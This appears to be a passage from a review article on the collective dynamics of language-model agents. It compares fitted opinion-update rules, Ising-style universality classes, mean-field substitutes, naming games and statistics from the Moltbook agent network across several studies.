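*F* is the sum of the friendly neighbours' answers and *U* the sum of the unfriendly neighbours' answers, each counted as +1 or −1. Of the three couplings, *a* is the pull of any connection, *b* is the extra pull of a friendly one, and *c* is the amount by which unfriendliness reduces the pull. Only the combinations *a* + *b* and *a* − *c* affect the predictions, so the data cannot determine all three couplings separately. The bias *g* differs between agents. El and colleagues calculated it from embeddings of the persona and the question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The rule therefore has more parameters than it appears to, because calculating *g* takes a weight for every number in the list.

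Most answers do not change from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicted no change would often be right. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the separate success rates for agents that keep +1, keep −1, switch to +1 and switch to −1. Always predicting no change then scores 50% for a single round. The table shows the results for political statements on random networks that they had not used for fitting.

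| Model | Weight of a friendly neighbour | Weight of an unfriendly neighbour | Accuracy one round ahead | Accuracy over eight rounds | Predicting no change over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 86% | 77% | 64% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 79% | 69% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 81% | 70% | 62% |

The forecasts over eight rounds start from the agents' first answers and apply the rule repeatedly, so errors accumulate. The gain over predicting no change is modest. For mathematics, accuracy was 76–85% one round ahead and 61–68% over eight rounds. For Gemma and Llama, the eight-round forecasts were hardly better than those of a mean-field rule that ignored the network.

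The weights explain why most communities moved towards consensus instead of splitting into two stable camps. A lasting split needs unfriendly neighbours to push about as hard as friendly ones pull. Only GPT-4o-mini agents discussing politics had a clear push, and it was much weaker than the pull.

The rule also worked on types of network it had not been fitted to. For GPT-4o-mini, El and colleagues fitted it on random networks and applied it to square grids, triangular grids and networks with a simpler pattern of friendly and unfriendly ties. Accuracy was between 85% and 98% one round ahead. Over eight rounds it ranged from 60% to 89% and was lowest on triangular grids. In a separate experiment with 32 GPT-5.6-sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, they refitted the rule on some questions and tested it on others. For political statements, accuracy was 82% one round ahead and 70% over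 eight rounds. For mathematics, it was 80% and 67%.

The rule leaves out some of the information in the messages. On mathematics problems, communities with a wrong initial majority switched to the right answer more often than communities with a right initial majority switched to a wrong one. To describe this, El and colleagues needed five couplings, with separate values for neighbours who were right and wrong. In all four models, friendly neighbours had more influence when their answer was right, presumably because their reasons were better. On political statements, three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

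El and colleagues also sorted communities into five types of outcome, such as a majority that persists, a majority that switches and a split that never resolves. Simulations with the fitted rule reproduced the share of each type to within about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics, although the largest error was about ten. Predicting the outcome of a particular community is harder, because four runs with the same personas, question and network often ended in different types of outcome. So even someone who knew the agents' rule exactly could give only the odds of each outcome for such a community.

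## Do language-model agents form a universality class, or resist coarse description?

The S-shaped curve that fits most language models describes how one agent chooses between two options. Models can share this curve without belonging to the same universality class, which requires that order in large groups grow with the same critical exponents near the threshold. They can also belong to the same class without sharing the curve.

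Suppose agents follow the curve exactly, have no bias and each see *z* neighbours. If the neighbours' answers add up to *S*, the majority an agent sees is *m* = *S*/*z*, and the curve becomes the update rule of the Ising model with *J* = β/*z*. The group's behaviour then depends on who sees whom.

| What each agent sees | Majority force β needed for a lasting majority | Order-parameter exponent |
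|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Six neighbours on a cubic grid | 1.33 | 0.326 |
| Four neighbours on a square grid | 1.76 | 0.125 |
| Two neighbours on a line | No value is enough | None |

Conversely, agents with a different S-shaped curve could have the same exponents on the same grid, as long as they treat both options alike. If every agent sees all the others, almost any such curve gives an exponent of one half, so finding that value would reveal little about language models, and a grid is a better test.

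### Three small models on a square grid

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this with three small models. Identical agents fill a square grid whose opposite edges are joined, and each has the state "yes" or "no". At each step, the program tells a randomly chosen agent the states of its four neighbours and asks it to choose a state. The control parameter is the sampling temperature. Because models tend to favour one word, De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half of the runs.

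Each model's susceptibility peaked at some temperature, and the peak grew as a power of the grid's width, *L*. De Nobili also fitted the individual choices with the Ising rule plus a constant bias. In this rule, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)), where *x* is the bias plus the coupling times *S*.

| Model | Power of *L* | Coupling to neighbours | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | About 0.35 at the lowest temperature | 2.8 at the lowest temperature |
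| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 | About 0 | Falls from 2.7 to nearly 0 by a temperature of 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4, and substantial throughout |
| Ising model at its critical point | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

Phi-4-mini matches the Ising value, but De Nobili considers this a coincidence. Neighbours have very little influence on Phi-4-mini agents, so the agents cannot form the grid-wide patches of agreement that make the peak grow in the Ising model. They agree at low temperatures because they are all biased toward the same word.

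Bias also dominated the other two models. At the lowest temperature, a Llama agent still picks the word it is biased towards about 94% of the time when all four of its neighbours choose the other word. A bias replaces the Ising transition with a crossover. Raising the temperature weakens both the coupling and the bias, so none of the three models passes through the Ising critical point.

Mistral's exponent of 2 probably arises because De Nobili pooled runs with original and swapped labels. At a temperature of 1.2, the average state was about 1 with the original labels and about −0.5 with the swapped ones. This difference has the same effect as a shared input that varies between runs. On a grid 35 units wide, it alone would give a susceptibility of about 64, compared with a measured peak of about 80. Smaller differences between runs might also explain why Phi-4-mini's susceptibility grows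 with the size of the grid, since the susceptibility of agents who ignore one another does not depend on grid size.

The grids used to estimate the exponents were 10 to 24 units wide, or up to 30 for Mistral, but such estimates need a tenfold range of widths. Odd and even widths also gave different exponents. De Nobili reports that other wordings of the prompt can greatly change the balance between coupling and bias. The results therefore apply to three small models and one prompt, and a model that follows majorities strongly might behave differently.

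Larger grids take many queries if every update needs a new one. The study used about a billion, and a single run on a grid 100 units wide would take 200 million. But these agents have no memory, and four neighbours with two states each can produce only 16 different prompts. An experimenter could measure the 16 probabilities at each temperature and then simulate grids of any size without querying the model again. This would settle which universality class, if any, such a grid belongs to.

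### Equilibrium in one agent and in a group

The standard theory of the Ising model also assumes detailed balance, meaning that in the long run each change from one state to another happens as often as the reverse. A system with this property has an energy function and does not run in cycles. One test is that, for any three states A, B and C, multiplying the probabilities of the steps from A to B, B to C and C to A must give the same result as multiplying those of the three reverse steps.

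In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied this test to single agents. In one task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, Z = 26) and had to reply with another. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words in 20,000 attempts. For 140 sets of three words, the products in the two directions agreed within the errors.

In another task, agents repeatedly proposed formulas to fit a set of data. The researchers assigned each formula a value that works like an energy and used it to predict how much more likely each step was than its reverse. The correlation between predicted and measured ratios was 0.92, compared with about 0.97 for simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly. For the words, it was 0.77, compared with 0.90. For agents that moved between meaningless random numbers, the correlations were only 0.37 and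 0.43, so a high correlation is not guaranteed. Detailed balance is therefore a fair approximation for some single agents.

A single agent with two options and fixed neighbours always satisfies detailed balance, because it can only switch back and forth, but a group of agents may not. For example, if agent A copies agent B while B chooses the opposite of A, the pair cycles through its four joint states for ever. Groups of language models could behave like this if some agents follow the majority and others oppose it, or if influence runs in only one direction. De Nobili suspects that the difference between odd and even grids is a sign of such cycles but did not test for detailed balance directly.

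### What each agent sees

A population outside any known universality class may still have a simple description. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asked when a formula with two to twelve parameters, fitted to a few hundred or thousand of a model's answers, can replace every agent in a simulated society. That depends mainly on what the agents see.

| What agents respond to | Error of a substitute that uses only the population average |
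|---|---|
| One signal that everyone sees | Shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents |
| A separate signal in each community | Shrinks with the number of communities, but not with *N* |
| Their own neighbours | Depends on the network, and may not shrink at all |

If ten communities each receive a slightly distorted signal, the population's behaviour reflects only ten random distortions, however many agents each community has. When every agent receives the same signal, having 100 times as many agents makes the error ten times smaller. Related evidence comes from *Indirect tipping* (2026), which simulated four models and found that the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention approached the mean-field prediction as the population grew.

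A curved response can also cause an error that does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose an agent works with a probability of 50%, 90% or 95% when it perceives a signal of 0, 1 or 2. If half the agents perceive 0 and the other half perceive 2, on average 72.5% of all agents work. A substitute that uses the average signal, 1, predicts 90%.

Itkin found this effect in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model decides whether each household works and how much it spends. DeepSeek's spending decisions responded almost linearly to the signal, so the error kept shrinking as the population grew, even when each agent misread the signal in its own way. Its decisions about work levelled off at strong signals, and the error stayed at 0.018 in populations of 100 to 3,200 agents. Itkin had not predicted this, but the curvature of the fitted response accounts for all of that error.

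The same tests checked three predictions on 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies: the error disappears with a shared signal, it persists with community signals, and treating each community separately removes it. All three held in every set except GPT-4o mini's. However, the tests fed artificial signals to fitted response curves, so they show only that the curves average out as the mathematics requires, and live groups of agents might not keep following them.

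Comparisons with the full economic simulation depend heavily on the set-up. EconAgent's published correlation between inflation and unemployment is −0.62. Itkin's substitute gave −0.43 when fitted to answers that DeepSeek produced directly, and −0.73 when the prompt asked it to reason first. Another published result, a correlation of −0.92 between changes in output and unemployment, is uninformative because households that decide at random whether to work give −1.00. This happens because the number of workers almost entirely determines output in this economy.

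### The critical group size as a reading limit

Itkin also examined why some models stop agreeing in large groups. In the earlier experiments on majority-following, the critical group size was the size above which a group was very unlikely to become unanimous. Itkin instead defines it as the size at which β falls to 1, the threshold for a lasting majority.

The two definitions can give different results. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 at every size, so by Itkin's definition it has no critical size. But if its agents followed the curve exactly, about 3% of them would dissent at any moment. A group of 50 would be unanimous about a quarter of the time, and a group of 1,000 practically never.

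By Itkin's definition, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 have no critical size either. The estimated critical size is about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. As the list of opinions grew longer, these three models still recognised a large majority but became worse at recognising a small majority. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side along with the list, its β stopped falling.

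This suggests that the limit reflects how well an agent reads a long list. A program that adds a tally to the prompt may remove the limit without changing the agents' willingness to conform. Despite its name, the critical group size is unrelated to a critical point in physics, because no correlation length diverges there.

### Better forecasts of agents, worse forecasts of groups

A model that accurately predicts individual choices can still fail to reproduce the behaviour of the group. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of the simulated discussions published by El and colleagues. In all 16 combinations of model, question type and test, rules that used the opinions of an agent's neighbours predicted its next answer better than rules that used only the group average.

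The gain for the group was smaller. On new questions, using the neighbours' opinions reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the networks were also new, the estimated gain was 0.02, but the uncertainty range included zero. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved the predictions for individuals in 15 of the 16 combinations but produced no measurable gain for the group.

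The ranking of the rules reversed in one case, when Llama 3.1 8B agents discussed new political statements on new networks (see table). The middle column shows the penalty for giving a low probability to the answer an agent chose.

| Information used by the rule | Penalty for individual answers | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
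| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin chose this case because the reversal was so clear, and the neighbours' opinions did reduce the error for the group in 14 of the 16 combinations. But the case shows how errors can grow when a forecast for the whole group has to build on the rule's own predictions, whereas researchers scoring individual answers give the rule the real opinions from the previous round. With β = 1.5, a spurious majority of 0.01 grows to about 0.25 in eight rounds. A rule that ignores the other agents cannot amplify errors in this way.

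A forecaster therefore has to test a fitted rule on whole groups. Even when the S-shaped curve fits well, the error that matters most for a group may be too small to notice in individual answers.

### Memory, conversation and markets

Agents with memory are harder to summarise. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, let a language model decide whether the listener in a naming game accepts the speaker's word. They described each model by the rate at which it accepts a word already on its list and the rate at which it accepts a new one. A mean-field calculation with two competing words predicts agreement if three times the first rate minus twice the second exceeds 1.

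This works poorly for Phi-3. At a temperature of 0.05, its rates are about 0.75 and 0, which easily satisfy the condition, but a group of 150 agents still had about seven words in use after 90,000 steps. At a temperature of 2, its rates are about 0.30 and 0.04, which fail the condition, but the group settled within about 10,000 steps. The agents at the lower temperature had each collected more than 30 words, which a two-word calculation leaves out.

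The wording of the prompt may also have affected the rates. The program asked "Do we add [word] to the list?" and counted "yes" as a sign that the listener knew the word, but a listener could sensibly say "yes" to a new word too.

In the original naming game, the time to reach agreement grows as the number of agents to the power 1.5. The exponent fitted for the language models changed with temperature and exceeded 1.5 for the noisiest model. But the groups had only 50 to 150 agents, a range too narrow to show whether the differences would persist in larger groups.

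A simple formula can sometimes describe open-ended conversation. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had agents argue about contested topics on random networks and used another model to score each post for or against. They fitted formulas in which an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its present opinion, its initial opinion and its neighbours' opinions. Adding a pull towards a fixed opinion, which depends on the model and the topic, reduced the error in the average opinion by up to 88%. The pattern was similar for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Weighted averages like these have no threshold, so they can describe a discussion without placing it in any universality class.

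Other experiments show larger differences between models. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after its parts have all been replaced. Two models reached different patterns of opinion on the same networks. The results also depended on the sizes of the opposing groups, how often like-minded agents were connected, and whether agents knew their neighbours' opinions. Fitted parameters might account for all this, but nobody could predict one model's results from the other's without measuring those parameters.

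*WolfSociety* (2026) simulated a richer setting, a financial society in which some agents are harmful. The share of harmful agents needed to cause a collapse fell as the society grew from 100 to 1,000 agents. The exponent for this decline was between 0.27 and 0.33 for each of five language models, so a society ten times larger collapsed at roughly half the share. These similar exponents are weak evidence for a universality class, because two sizes are too few to show whether the decline follows a power law. The decline also appeared when fixed rules replaced the language models, so it may come from the simulated market.

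### Moltbook and other agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from a much larger population. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers eight months of data, with about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents.

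Many of Moltbook's statistics resemble those of human platforms. A few posts and communities attract most of the activity, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. One clear difference is that posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79. This exponent held up in checks for downvotes, the author's popularity and the age of the post.

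The number of comments per Moltbook post followed a clean power law during the launch, but over eight months a log-normal distribution fitted the largest discussions better. The exponents of Moltbook's heavy tails differ from Reddit's. Since Moltbook copies Reddit's design, the similarities between the two sites might come from the way the platform displays posts rather than from a resemblance between agents and people.

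The reply network differs more from human networks. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) analysed 17,417 agents a few days after Moltbook launched. The number of connections was typical for a human network of that size, but the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming connections. Agents rarely replied to those who replied to them, and connected groups of three were less common than in random networks with the same number of links per agent. A forecaster who relied on the total number of connections would therefore misjudge how information spreads.

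Neither study can show how independently the agents acted, because people write the agents' instructions. A security company found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, most of which never posted. About half of the comments collected were spam, which De Marzo and colleagues excluded.

In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied another population outside the laboratory and reproduced most of its collective statistics using three copying models with one free parameter each. In these models, an agent chooses an option about as often as that option appears in what it can see, whereas agents with a strong majority force choose the majority's option more often than it appears. The voter model also uses proportional copying, and it belongs to a different class from the Ising model on a square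 grid. Even the shape of the individual response may therefore depend on the situation.

### Where a coarse description is likely to work

A group of identical agents that all see the same information is the easiest to describe with a few parameters. Copies of one model have no quenched disorder (fixed differences between individuals), so measuring one agent measures them all. If each agent also sees the whole group, a mean-field equation is nearly exact for large groups. Human populations are rarely this uniform, and their members rarely see the whole group.

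Mixed populations are manageable, since Okawa could predict the behaviour of a mixture of three models from separate measurements of each. Larger mixtures with strong opposing biases remain untested. Replacing a model is more disruptive. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, with the same prompts and number of agents, could turn a group that never agrees into one that always does, so each update calls for new measurements.

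Open-ended tasks are harder to describe coarsely because someone must first decide which number should represent a conversation. Recording each post only as for or against leaves out its reasons, which probably mattered in El and colleagues' mathematics problems.

Nobody has yet shown that two language models share critical exponents because their agents influence one another in the same way. For now, a forecaster can measure the constants for a particular model, prompt and arrangement of which agents see which others, much as an engineer would for a new fluid. The engineer can also take the fluid's critical exponents from a known universality class, but the only comparable shortcut for language-model agents is the mean-field equation, which applies when they all see one another and keep no memory.
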